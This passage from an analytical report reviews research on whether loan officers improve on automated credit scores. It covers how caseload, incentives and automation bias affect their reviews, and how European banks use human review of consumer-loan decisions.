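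The Consumer Credit Directive may add to the caseload. Suppose the example bank's software refuses 180 applicants a day and one in five asks for a review. The 15 officers then have 336 cases a day instead of 300, and about 16 minutes for each instead of 18. If all 180 asked, there would be 480 cases and just over 11 minutes for each. A bank that handled these requests without hiring anyone would give refused customers the review they are entitled to, but its officers would have less time for the yellow cases, where the bank relies on their review to keep its decisions outside Article 22.

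## Do loan officers improve on the score?

Reviews take up officers' time, so a bank needs to know whether officers decide better than the score alone. Four studies compare lending decisions made with different amounts of human judgement and automated scoring. They suggest that officers improve on a score when they know something it leaves out. Officers tend to do worse than the software when they weigh the same data again or have their own reasons to approve a loan. None of the studies took place in a European bank, only one concerns consumer loans, and none varied officers' caseloads.

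### People against software

The clearest result in favour of software comes from American car loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large lender that buys loans from car dealers. The lender randomly assigned each application to either its new automated underwriting system or a human underwriter, an employee who decides on applications. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 6.8% lower.

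These are relative differences. In slides on the same experiment, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) report that about 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The default rate on the software's loans was 1.6 points lower, which implies roughly 22% for the software and 23.5% for the underwriters. The software also charged 0.44 points more interest.

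Because the lender assigned applications at random, neither the people nor the software could pick the easy ones. But the lender competes for each loan, and a higher interest rate can drive a customer away, so a higher profit per loan doesn't prove that the software earned more in total. The experiment compared people alone with software alone, whereas a German risk analyst sees the automated rating before deciding. The borrowers were also far riskier than those in the example bank's referral band.

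The software's lead over the underwriters was 4.1 percentage points of profit among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. It was 3.6 points among the borrowers with the most debt relative to income and 1.3 points among those with the least. Jansen and colleagues also estimated how hard each loan's outcome was to predict, and the underwriters fell further behind as the difficulty rose.

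One likely reason is that people struggle to combine many figures. Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning model at a Chinese small-business lender. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the officers used fewer of the recorded facts than the model, tended to treat each fact's effect as linear, and gave too much weight to striking figures.

However, a World Economic Forum column (2014) argued that loan officers added value despite their biases, even though the lender's algorithm used more than 700 data points about each borrower. *When Models Fail* shows that car lenders still differ widely in how much they automate. One possible reason to keep underwriters is that models learn from past loans. In a shock such as the pandemic, a good payment record reveals little about whether the borrower still has work.

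### What officers know that the data leave out

Officers can improve more on the score when they have facts of their own to add. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), which reports the slider experiment mentioned earlier, studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. An outside company's model gave all of them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half could change the recommended limit by moving a slider. The scoring company told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

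The suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations but didn't lend more overall. They raised some customers' limits a lot and made small cuts to a larger number of limits. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among their customers than in the other group.

The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms with accounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model already used much of the public information about such firms. When there is little public information about a firm, a supplier may still know from the firm's orders and from conversations whether it will pay.

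Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The experiment was short, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. They chose the groups based on earlier theory, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk of a chance finding. Trade credit also differs from a consumer loan because the supplier charges no interest and deals with the customer regularly.

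The loan officers that Chen and colleagues studied are in a position closer to that of a European risk analyst, although they lend to small businesses in China. Their lender's AI makes a recommendation based on more than 20,000 variables. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decides. The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and estimated what each would have earned on the AI's terms. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's. The officers did better than the AI on 57% of the loans and worse on 43%.

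That average gain is uncertain because the estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. For the 61% of loans that the AI had recommended refusing, it also assumes that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate. The officers approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended but earned only 9% more profit, and the larger amounts explain most of the gain. A lender with plenty of money might welcome the extra lending, but one with limited funds would care more about the profit on each yuan, which may have been no better.

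The differences among the officers' loans are more informative. Officers had to write down their reasons, so Chen and colleagues could see what the officers had learned about each borrower. The table uses figures from Chen and colleagues' slides to compare the officers' contribution to profit on loans with and without a given feature, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution |
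|---|---|
| Officer notes that family members support the borrower | +0.46 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer discusses the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| An existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | −0.48 |
| Front-line employee on the case works in a remote area | −0.60 |
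| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals that day | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The first four rows show the value of soft information. One officer found that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation that was now finished. The AI had data on the debts but probably not on the reason for them. On a 10,000-euro loan, a difference of 0.44 percentage points would be worth 44 euros.

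These gains are modest and depend partly on the assumptions. Only two of the five measures of soft information still had a statistically significant effect when the researchers assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their credit limit, up to the maximum the AI would have allowed. The sample contains only approved loans, because the company may not keep data on applicants it refuses, so it can't be used to judge whether officers were right to turn anyone down.

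### When officers have other interests

Some of the losses in the table probably come from agency problems, which arise when someone acting for an organisation has interests that differ from its own. An officer may be lenient with a borrower from their home area. An officer who has approved fewer loans than colleagues may approve a doubtful one to catch up, and the Chinese lender encouraged this by showing everyone's progress on a large screen. Front-line employees may also make an application look better than it is. Officers are supposed to visit and monitor these employees, which is harder in remote areas.

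From July 2024, the lender judged officers on their borrowers' default rate as well as the number of loans they approved, weighting the two equally. Chen and colleagues compared the first half of 2024 with the second. The loss on loans to borrowers from the officer's home province fell from 1.57 percentage points to 0.31, while the benefit of learning about family support grew from 0.20 to 0.79. But the loss when officers were behind their colleagues rose from 0.60 to 0.94. Officers also did worse than before on borrowers with loans elsewhere, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement too much when more depended on it; one told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model."

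The new policy applied to everyone at once, and the lender separated its lending and sales departments at around the same time, so some of the change may have other causes. The figures still suggest that a bank can make better use of officers' knowledge by holding them responsible for how loans turn out, though this doesn't solve every problem.

Cut-offs can create agency problems too. For risky borrowers, the American car lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value and charged more for them. Its underwriters were competing with other lenders, and they could win a risky borrower's loan just below 125% without asking for an exception. Jansen and colleagues found that the borrowers whom underwriters approved just below the cut-off had lower credit scores and more debt. Three years later, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'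 loans.

An adviser at a European bank could have a similar motive even without the power to approve loans. If the adviser earns a bonus for each loan and knows that the car buyer is a few points short of a green light, entering a slightly lower figure for the buyer's existing debts might raise the score enough. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) cites 2013 research in which loan officers paid per loan distorted the data they entered when the score alone decided. Removing officers' discretion over the decision may therefore lead them to distort the data instead.

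Lending more generously can be in the lender's interest. In the slider experiment, suppliers with more discretion had worse results with customers whom several suppliers were competing for. But their total orders grew 68% more than the other group's, so they may have accepted late payment in return for sales. A bank should decide openly whether it wants this trade-off, because an officer with a sales target may make it anyway.

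### How a score can make people decide

A score can affect people's work even when it adds no new information. Paravisini and Schoar ran a trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Its loan officers visit applicants and might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch. A committee, usually made up of that officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists, then discusses the application. If the committee can't decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer to collect more information.

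The researchers divided 1,421 applications at random into three groups. In the first, the committee saw no score. In the second, it saw the score from the start. In the third, it made a provisional decision first, knowing it would see the score immediately afterwards. The score used information the loan officer had already collected, including impressions such as how well the applicant knew the business.

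Without a score, committees failed to decide 11% of applications. A score reduced this share by 4.6 percentage points and roughly halved referrals to the regional manager. With a score, committees also spent about 45 seconds longer per application than their usual 4 minutes and 40 seconds. Most of the extra time went to cases that were already slow to decide.

In the third group, about three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before the committee saw the score, and committees never reversed a provisional refusal, so the main effect can't have come from new information. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score gave committees a stronger incentive to use what they already knew. A member might worry less about blame for a default if the score supported the decision. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013), an earlier version of the study, suggests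 that committees may also have found it more embarrassing to pass an easy case to the boss once everyone could see that it was easy.

The evidence that the loans got better is weaker. Default rates did not differ measurably among the three groups. In a separate comparison with similar branches that had no scores, defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower and returns 1.5 points higher, but the statistical evidence was weak. By the third month, committees decided just as many cases without a score as with one, probably because they had learned to guess it, so the trial may understate the effect of the scores.

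The third group is the most interesting for a European bank because it suggests that officers can take a first opinion seriously even though they are about to see a score. But the Colombian committees approved nearly every application they decided and mostly adjusted the loan amount. They also discussed cases together, with a research assistant in the room. An analyst working alone through yellow cases might enter a quick guess and wait for the rating.

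### Complex data and missing facts

Banks often justify human review by arguing that complex cases need judgement. The American underwriters did worst on complex cases, which seems to contradict this. But a case can be complex because its data are hard to weigh or because an important fact isn't in the data.

Jansen and colleagues measured how hard it was to predict a default from the data. For example, an applicant may have a low income, several loans, an old bankruptcy and a good recent payment record. All of this is in the file, but it is hard to judge how much each fact matters in combination with the others. A model trained on thousands of similar borrowers will usually do this better than an officer.

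The man living on severance pay was a simpler case, once an officer knew his situation. His empty income field would have caused the same problem for a more sophisticated model as it did for the bank's software.

The other studies fit this distinction. The Chinese officers did worst compared with the AI when borrowers had loans from other lenders, which were already in the AI's data. They did better when they learned that a son would help with repayments or that a lawsuit was nearly over. The suppliers' discretion helped most with firms with little public information.

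A young applicant with almost no credit history is hard to score, and important facts are missing too. Jansen and colleagues had thought people might do better with such thin files because they can consider subtler information. But the underwriters they studied received applications through dealers and probably had little chance to learn more about the buyer. They also wanted to win the loan. A missing fact is therefore a good reason for a referral only if the officer can find it and has no strong motive to misjudge it.

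### Which applications should go to an officer?

The two applicants in the earlier example both have a PD of 5%, though one has a new job and the other has complete records but an uneven income. The car loan earns the bank 400 euros if repaid and loses it 6,000 euros on default, so the bank can expect to earn 80 euros from each applicant.

Suppose a phone call would reveal whether the new job is permanent. Half of such applicants have a permanent job and a PD of 2%, and the other half have a temporary job and a PD of 8%. The bank can then expect to earn 272 euros from an applicant with a permanent job and to lose 112 euros on one with a temporary job. If the officer approves only the first kind, the average profit per application is

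½ × 272 + ½ × 0 = 136 euros

The call therefore adds 56 euros, or 41 euros after the 15-euro cost of the review. If the officer learns nothing new about the applicant with the uneven income, the review loses 15 euros. An officer who is behind on approvals and approves the loan whatever the answer also wastes the 15 euros on the first applicant.

To pick out the first applicant, a bank could add a rule that refers cases outside its referral band when an important field is empty, two entries contradict each other, or the applicant's situation has just changed. The rule should also cover applicants the software would refuse outright, such as the man with the severance pay.

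If the example bank's software refuses 180 applicants a day and the rule picks out one in ten, officers get 18 more cases. They then have 318 a day and about 17 minutes for each instead of 18. The bank could free up the time by letting the software decide 18 cases in the referral band whose records are complete and where a conversation is unlikely to help. It would need a legal basis under Article 22 for those automated decisions and would have to check that the model is reliable for such applicants.

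The bank also has to give officers a way to find information that the score leaves out. An analyst who sees only the file that the software has already scored is in much the same position as the American underwriters. The analyst could learn something new from a phone call to the applicant or a note from the adviser who met her.

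## What happens to review when caseloads rise?

Phone calls and notes help only if the officer has time for them, and officers have less time on busy days. No known study has measured how caseload affects the review of scores in a European bank. The closest evidence comes from a Chinese bank, where a computer program gave officers more applications on some days than on others. Three other studies cover tiredness during the working day, busy officers' use of soft information, and attention to an accurate system's advice.

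### A bank where workloads varied by chance

Huang and colleagues obtained the bank's records of about 146,000 applications for personal loans. Ninety-two officers at its headquarters decided them between April 2013 and April 2014. The typical loan was 60,000 yuan, then just under 10,000 dollars, for one to three years. Local branches collected the documents and set the terms, so the headquarters officers only had to approve or refuse each application, and they approved 34%.

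An officer typically decided 19 applications a day, ranging from about 10 on quiet days to 27 on busy ones. Each file contained an application form of 10 to 20 pages, a credit report of about 10 pages and supporting documents that could run to hundreds more. The median review took 18 minutes, and a quarter of reviews took less than seven. Officers at the example bank also have 18 minutes per review when it refers 25% of applications.

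Officers told Huang and colleagues that they used a few labels to decide how much time to spend on a file. The labels showed whether the applicant worked for the state, was a local resident rather than a migrant, owned a home, had regular pay, and could produce job and income certificates from an acceptable employer. The researchers combined the first two into a measure of social status and the others into a measure of economic status, and divided the applicants into a higher and a lower group on each.

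The median review took 25 minutes for applicants of higher social status and 12 minutes for those of lower status. Officers approved 52% of the first group and 18% of the second. Differences in risk probably explain part of this gap, but the groups overlapped a lot. Of the lower-status applicants officers refused, 47% earned more than the median higher-status applicant they approved.

### Approve at once, examine or refuse at once

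Huang and colleagues explain this behaviour with the model mentioned earlier, which weighs the profit on a loan against the effort of examining the file. The officer knows the average default rate of the applicant's group from the labels. By examining the file, the officer can also learn how this applicant differs from the average, but this has a cost in time and effort, c. If the interest rate is r, the applicant's PD is p, and a default loses the whole loan, the expected profit on each euro lent is

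r − (1 + r) × p

The officer has three options:

- Approving at once earns this profit at the group's average PD.
- Refusing at once earns nothing.
- Examining the file lets the officer approve only the profitable applicants, but costs c whatever the result.

Examining an application is worth the cost only if it has a reasonable chance of changing the decision. As an illustration, the researchers set the interest rate at 10%, the cost of attention at 2% of the loan, and the standard deviation of applicants' PDs around their group's average at 8 percentage points. With these values, the officer should approve applicants without examination if their group's average PD is below 5.8%, refuse them without examination if it is above 12.4%, and examine those in between.

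On a busy day the officer's wage is the same, but each minute spent on one file is taken from another file or from the officer's evening, so the cost of attention rises. If that cost reaches 3% of the loan, the officer examines only groups with an average probability of default between 8.1% and 10.1%. Above about 3.5%, the officer examines no applicants.

Suppose one applicant's group has an average PD of 11% and another's has 7%. On a quiet day, the officer examines both files, but on a busy day the officer immediately refuses the first applicant and approves the second. The gap between the groups grows even if the officer is not prejudiced. Decisions about both groups also get worse, because the officer no longer finds the good borrowers in the first group or the bad ones in the second.

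### What happened on busy days?

Comparing busy and quiet days could mislead, because an officer who wants an easy day might refuse everyone quickly, and the records would then show a busy day with many refusals. The researchers therefore also estimated how busy each officer was from the number of applications the program had assigned them that day and on the three working days before. According to bank employees, officers had no influence over these assignments. The assigned workload was also unrelated to the officers' backlogs and to the applicants' recorded creditworthiness.

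A second version counted only assignments from other provinces. If an officer receives many applications from one province, an applicant from another province gets less of the officer's time for reasons unrelated to her or her region.

The table compares the busiest tenth with the least busy tenth, using the study's regression results for social status.

| Change from least busy to busiest | By cases decided that day | By cases assigned | By cases assigned from other provinces |
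|---|---|---|---|
| Review time, lower status | −41% | −20% | −16% |
| Review time, higher status | −31% | −9% | −5% |
| Approval rate, lower status | −8.1 points | −3.6 points | −3.6 points |
| Approval rate, higher status | −1.8 points (could be chance) | +4.5 points | +3.6 points |

Huang and colleagues report that the review times in the first column fell by 53% and 38%. Those figures are differences in logarithms, equivalent to ordinary percentage falls of 41% and 31%. The fall of 8.1 percentage points in approvals is large because officers initially approved only 18% of lower-status applicants, so the approval rate fell by 45%.

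The effects on lower-status applicants are much smaller when the researchers use the workload predicted from case assignments instead of the number of cases officers decided. One reason is that they measured review time as the gap between decisions, so an officer who decides more cases in a day will almost inevitably have shorter gaps. The predicted workload also varied less. The smaller estimates are safer for judging how extra work affects review. In these estimates, extra work still reduces review time and approvals for lower-status applicants, and it increases approvals for higher-status ones, as the model predicts for groups that officers approve at once.

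Officers handled part of the extra work by working overtime, which they did on about 20% of the least busy days and more than 60% of the busiest. They could leave some cases for later, but supervisors might speak to them if a backlog lasted more than two or three days.

The reasons for refusal also changed. Officers chose from a list of 127, some of which showed that the officer had made an extra check, such as phoning a reference who gave conflicting information. On busy days, officers gave such reasons less often for lower-status applicants but about as often for higher-status ones. This evidence is indirect and covers only refusals, but it suggests that busy officers made fewer of the calls that can turn up a missing fact, mainly for applicants they already expected to refuse.

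The researchers had no data on repayment, so they can't tell whether the refusals on busy days cost the bank money or whether the quick approvals led to more defaults. From the bank's point of view, the officers may have been using scarce time sensibly.

Credit scores were also unavailable in China at the time, so officers had to find their own shortcuts. Because they refused two-thirds of all applicants, refusal was the natural choice when they were rushed. In the example bank's referral band, where PDs run from 2.0% to 7.4%, a hurried officer might just as easily approve.

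### Tired officers or busy officers?

Another common explanation for hasty review is decision fatigue, the idea that people who have made many decisions start to choose whatever takes the least effort. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, looked for it in a department of a large bank where businesses that had trouble making their loan payments could ask for easier terms.

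In March 2016 the bank recorded 95,041 requests. Its software decided 64,950 of them, the relatively straightforward ones, without an officer. The department's 30 full-time officers decided 26,501 of the rest, averaging 46 a day each, and refused 60%. The requests left to officers resemble the referral band at a European bank.

Before 11:00, a typical request had a 36% chance of approval. Between 12:00 and 14:00 the chance was about 4 percentage points lower. It recovered between 15:00 and 17:00, then fell by almost 4 points again. The workflow system determined the order of the cases, so officers couldn't save the difficult ones for later. Repayment also didn't vary with the time of the decision in a way that would explain the midday dip.

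Baer and Schnall estimate that officers would have approved 569 more of the month's requests if they had decided all of them as they did before 11:00. Businesses were more likely to repay when the bank had approved their request, so the additional approvals would have led to an estimated 32 more repayments, worth $509,023.

That sum is much less certain than it looks. It works out at about 16,000 dollars per extra repayment, while the median loan balance was 3,570 dollars, so it probably depends heavily on a few large loans. Officers may also have approved the businesses that were more likely to repay anyway, for reasons missing from the data. In that case, approval helps less than estimated. About 230 of the 569 businesses repaid without easier terms. Approving their requests would have given them a concession they didn't need, and the estimate doesn't subtract the cost.

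The midday dip in approvals is better established, but time of day is not a measure of caseload. By noon, one officer may have decided 10 cases and another 40. Baer and Schnall didn't test whether approvals fell further for officers who had decided more cases, and they didn't know when anyone took a break. Hunger or a wish to clear the desk before lunch could cause the dip even on a quiet day. If so, a bank could halve its officers' caseload and still see the dip, but an earlier break might remove it without extra staff.

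The officers in this department also had more information than those in China. The bank's records included a credit rating for each business, and businesses with better ratings got more approvals. Decisions evidently still varied through the day, despite the ratings and the automatic handling of easier cases.

### Soft information on busy days

The previous studies measure how often officers approve loans, while *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) examines whether busy officers make worse ones. It covers 49,680 car, personal and home loans made between 2005 and 2008 by a large American credit union, a member-owned bank. The credit union's guidelines recommended refusing applicants with a credit score below 620 or debt payments above 45% of income. Officers could override the guidelines if they explained why in a shared note system.

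The researchers measured soft information by counting words in these notes about topics such as a borrower's family, job or feelings, and phrases such as "I think". Loans with more soft information generally turned out better. A typical increase (one standard deviation) lowered the chance that the credit union would write off the loan by 0.26 percentage points, from an average of 2.2%.

On busy days this benefit shrank or reversed. The same increase in soft information left the chance of a later default at the credit union 1.9 percentage points higher than on other days, against an average of 15.1% across all the loans. The chance was also about 1.2 points higher than with no soft information at all. The officers' use of credit scores and debt ratios was mostly as good on busy days as on others.

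Campbell and colleagues found little sign that American officers gave soft information less weight when they were busy. They suggest that the officers kept relying on the notes but thought less carefully about what they meant. If so, they made a different mistake from the Chinese officers, who examined some applicants less.

The harm was smaller when the officer who approved the loan had written most of the notes. This matters for German banks, where an adviser meets the customer and an analyst decides yellow cases. If the adviser writes that the car buyer is "confident about the new job", an analyst with time might ask whether the contract is permanent. A busy analyst might read the note as good news and approve the loan, although it describes only how the buyer feels.

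The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers counted a day as busy when an officer wrote unusually many words, which could come from a few complicated customers as well as from many simple ones. The sample contains only approved loans, so it can't show whether busy officers also refused good borrowers. But the researchers found similar results in some of their tests on loans from the call centre, where customers reached officers at random.

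### Do people pay less attention to a better system?

A busy officer may also stop checking because the system is usually right, which would be automation bias. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this outside lending by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to pick out candidates with good mathematical skills, and Dell'Acqua could check their choices against the candidates' real test results.

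His model resembles the one for the Chinese loan officers, except that the AI's rating, rather than a status label, makes some cases look obvious. A recruiter examines a candidate only if the rating leaves enough doubt. A more accurate AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates and misses more of the mistakes the AI still makes.

Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter one of three AI tools or none, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The table gives the results, rounded from his regression estimates, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

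| AI tool | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Almost always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The recruiters clearly spent more time on each application when they had the weakest tool. They may also have made better decisions with it than with the 85% tool, but the difference was one percentage point and could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the difference in favour of the weaker tool was larger and only just statistically significant.

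Dell'Acqua found that recruiters put less work into checking a better system but still disagreed with it too often. Those with the 85% tool would have done better if they had accepted every recommendation. Those with the almost perfect tool rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and were nearly always wrong to do so. A bank therefore can't take frequent overrides as proof of careful review.

The experiment gave every recruiter the same number of applications, so it doesn't show how workload affects attention. Loan officers who review only a referral band may also stay more alert than they would if they reviewed all applicants, because they know that every case they receive is doubtful.

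### What would a score change for a busy officer?

None of these four studies varied both the caseload and the quality of an automated recommendation, so we can only infer how a score affects a busy officer. Two answers are plausible.

The officer may use the score as Chinese officers used social status. Suppose the example bank's referral rate rises to 35%, which leaves officers just under 13 minutes per case. An officer sees that the car buyer now has 563 points, 3 above the cut-off for automatic refusal, and turns her down without phoning about her new job. The officer then quickly approves the next applicant, who has 597 points. Although the officer decided both cases, this review did little more than replace the bank's two cut-offs with one.

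Alternatively, the score may save officers time on simple cases that they can spend on difficult ones. Suppose half of the 420 daily cases have complete records, and the score lets officers settle each of these in 5 minutes. They would take 1,050 of the 5,400 minutes available, leaving almost 21 minutes for each of the other 210 cases, compared with 18 for every case before the referral rate rose.

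A bank could tell these possibilities apart by comparing busy days with quiet ones. The figures in the last row come from the earlier example, in which officers rejected many of the applicants with 575 points who would have defaulted.

| On busy days | If the score is a shortcut | If the score frees time |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Falls most for scores near a cut-off, even if a fact is missing | Falls for complete files but not where a fact is missing |
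| Phone calls to applicants | Become rarer in general | Continue where a fact is missing |
| Approvals | Follow the score more closely | Change little at any given score |
| Defaults among approved applicants with 575 points | Rise from 2.9% towards 4.5% | Stay near 2.9% |

The attention model gives a reason to expect the shortcut. An officer learns more about an individual applicant from a score than from a status label, so there is less left to learn from the file. Suppose the score cuts the remaining spread in PDs from 8 percentage points to 4. In the researchers' illustration, examining a file would then be worth at most about 1.8% of the loan, less than the 2% it costs, so the officer would examine no files even when caseloads are low.

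This assumes that the file mainly repeats what the score already covers. A phone call may reveal something the score leaves out, such as the severance pay of the man close to retirement. The call is then as useful as before, but the officer has to realise that a fact is missing, and can't tell from a score of 540 whether it comes from a long record of debts or an empty income field.

Even as a shortcut, a score should lead to fewer mistakes than the labels in China, such as migrant status, because it estimates repayment from the applicant's own record. Huang and colleagues expect that scores and automated screening could help lower-status applicants by easing officers' workload. The American results also suggest that a busy officer who relies on the score may do better than one who skims a colleague's notes. But if officers merely follow the score, the bank pays for reviews that add almost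 nothing to it.

A score can save officers more time when they get more simple cases. Officers at the Chinese bank received every application, so a score could have saved them a lot of reading. In a European referral band, the software has already removed the clearest cases, so the shortcut seems the more likely result when caseloads rise, unless the screen shows officers which files are missing a fact. A bank that checks only the average review time wouldn't notice the difference, because the average would be just under 13 minutes either way.

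## How much do loan officers in European banks review scores?

No known study has directly measured how much loan officers in European banks review scores for consumer loans. Banks have described their practice to the ECB, and bank staff in Germany have described theirs to researchers. Two older studies each used the loan records of a major European bank, and two experiments observed how European bankers treat an AI's advice. This evidence suggests that staff assess the applications that reach them, at least for larger loans, but that many applications for small loans never reach staff.

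### What banks told the ECB

At its 2025 workshops, the ECB asked banks whether a person is involved when AI scores credit applications. Ten of the 13 banks used AI to score applications, and the chart shows nine answers.

| Is a person involved in credit scoring? | Banks |
|---|---|
| No | 1 |
| Yes, a person manually reviews the AI's decisions | 1 |
| Yes, AI supports the decision but does not make it | 4 |
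| Other | 3 |

A person clearly takes part in the decision at five of the nine banks. The ECB doesn't explain the "other" category, which may include banks that automate only some loans. People are more involved in fraud detection, where five of nine banks manually review the AI's decisions and the other four use AI only as support.

The ECB says that AI supports human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans. It says in one place that banks "sometimes" automate decisions on these loans and in another that they "often" do. This exception could cover most of a bank's customers. Suppose a bank uses software to decide 10,000 loans of 5,000 euros each, and its staff decide 500 mortgages of 250,000 euros each. The staff then decide 71% of the money lent but fewer than 5% of the loans. If the bank based its answer on the amount lent, it could honestly say that AI only supports its decisions.

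Banks also define "human in the loop" differently. At some, the person only explains the decision to customers who ask, after it has been made, and may have no power to change it. Other banks give people a larger role when a loan is bigger, riskier or more complex.

All these answers come from the banks themselves, which have a reason to emphasise their staff's part because the law restricts decisions made by software alone.

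### What bank staff in Germany describe

Züger and colleagues held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit agencies, research and consumer groups, followed by 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to IT. The others included debt counsellors and representatives of the credit agency SCHUFA and the financial supervisor BaFin.

The researchers thought that risk analysts handling a yellow case did something comparable to assessing the applicant's finances from scratch, largely independently of the system's recommendation. If this is typical, analysts give yellow cases a real review.

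Staff can also take a case out of the automated process, as the adviser did for the man living on severance pay. Another banker recalled a home loan to parents on parental leave that he or she had never expected the bank to approve. An employee had found the family's situation understandable and suggested handling everything manually. In both cases, the applicants depended on an employee who noticed that the data fields didn't fit their situation and knew another way to proceed.

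Discretion can also hurt applicants. A financial researcher told the Berlin team about a lender that turns down applications that look good if the employee has a bad feeling about them. This happens more often with property loans than with consumer loans. The example is second-hand, but it shows that giving staff real power doesn't necessarily make their decisions better.

Züger and colleagues also identified several things that influence how staff use the recommendation:

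- Some people directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what their systems could do, which may make them less likely to question a result.
- An employee whose bonus depends on the volume of loans may take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts.
- Staff who fear serious consequences for a mistake may examine a case for longer but be less willing to depart from the recommendation.
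- Experienced staff work faster. One credit risk expert said that someone with ten years in the job quickly knows where to look.

The last two points make review times hard to interpret. A frightened analyst could spend half an hour on a file and then accept the system's answer, and an experienced one could find the decisive fact in five minutes.

The researchers drew these factors from conversations. They did not measure how strong each one is, how often staff override a recommendation or how long a review takes. The systems they heard about were rule-based, so staff may treat the machine-learning scores in the ECB's sample differently.

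### What loan records show

The best evidence that review in a European bank can change results comes from mortgages. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, analysed 76,372 applications that a major European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank used the same traffic-light scheme as the German banks. Its loan officers could approve 89% of the applications themselves, and the other 11% were yellow and went to a risk manager. (Berg left out the red cases, which were less than 1% of all applications.)

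The colour depended on the applicant's rating and the loan's size relative to the property's value. At first, only loans above 100% of the property's value were yellow. In May 2009 the bank extended yellow to some smaller loans for applicants with weaker ratings. Berg could therefore compare loans just on either side of the cutoff, and the newly yellow loans with similar ones from before the change.

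In both comparisons, a risk manager's involvement cut the default rate by more than half. For example, before May 2009, applicants with either of two better ratings defaulted on 5.3% of loans below the 100% line. Above the line, where the loans looked riskier but a risk manager had reviewed them, they defaulted on 1.8%.

The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they received, so they must have chosen their refusals well. Suppose 100 yellow applicants include 5 who would default. If the risk managers refuse 20 applicants and the default rate among the other 80 is 2.5%, 2 future defaulters are left, and the other 3 must have been among those refused. The risk managers would then have caught 60% of future defaulters, twice the share in the earlier calculation for the car loan, and turned away 17 of the 95 good borrowers. This assumes the whole improvement came from refusals,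 although loan officers may also have dropped weak applications once they knew a risk manager would look at them.

The risk managers never spoke to applicants. They received the documents electronically, asked the loan officer questions by phone or email, and usually answered within a day or two. In one case, they refused a loan for an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, because the applicants had not budgeted for the work and their income could not cover it. The rating evidently hadn't ruled out the loan, but a careful reader could see the problem in the file.

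Berg attributes the result largely to opposing incentives. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame for excessive defaults. Risk managers also had an unwritten commitment to approve a certain share of applications, which kept them from refusing too many.

The result may not apply to car loans. The average yellow application was for 139,000 euros, so the bank could spend much more time reviewing it than it could on a 10,000-euro loan. The change in May 2009 presumably also gave the risk managers more cases, but no known study has used that change to test whether their reviews got worse.

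### When officers change the data instead

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied all 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's software rejected every applicant whose rating was worse than the cut-off, and loan officers could not override it. But they could change the data and request a new rating, and they requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application.

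In one case, a customer wanted to borrow 4,000 euros. The officer entered a monthly income of 1,900 euros and debts of 23,000, and the rating came out one step below the cut-off. The officer then raised the income to 1,950 euros and cut the debts to 10,000, which was enough for approval. Next, the officer corrected the debts to 19,000 euros, saw the application fail again, changed them back to 10,000 and made the loan.

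The pattern of defaults suggests that many changes were not honest corrections, though some must have been. Loans with one standard deviation more rating attempts had a 10–15% higher default rate. Officers also made more attempts when the first rating fell just short of the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, the extra attempts shifted to ratings just short of the new one.

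Anyone who counted overrides at this bank would have found none, although its officers were clearly influencing decisions. The bank's main systems kept only the last attempt. Earlier attempts were kept only in a risk management system that the bank had rarely used, and most officers didn't know it recorded them.

High caseloads probably weren't the cause. The 5,634 officers handled about 43 applications each in 26 months, or fewer than two a month, while an officer at the example bank decides 20 a day. The officers in the study were branch employees and presumably had other work as well. Their bonus could reach a quarter of their salary and depended on the volume and terms of their loans, but not on defaults. The bank also left their sales targets unchanged when it tightened the cut-off. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of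 the study, likewise finds that officers with volume-based incentives significantly manipulated ratings.

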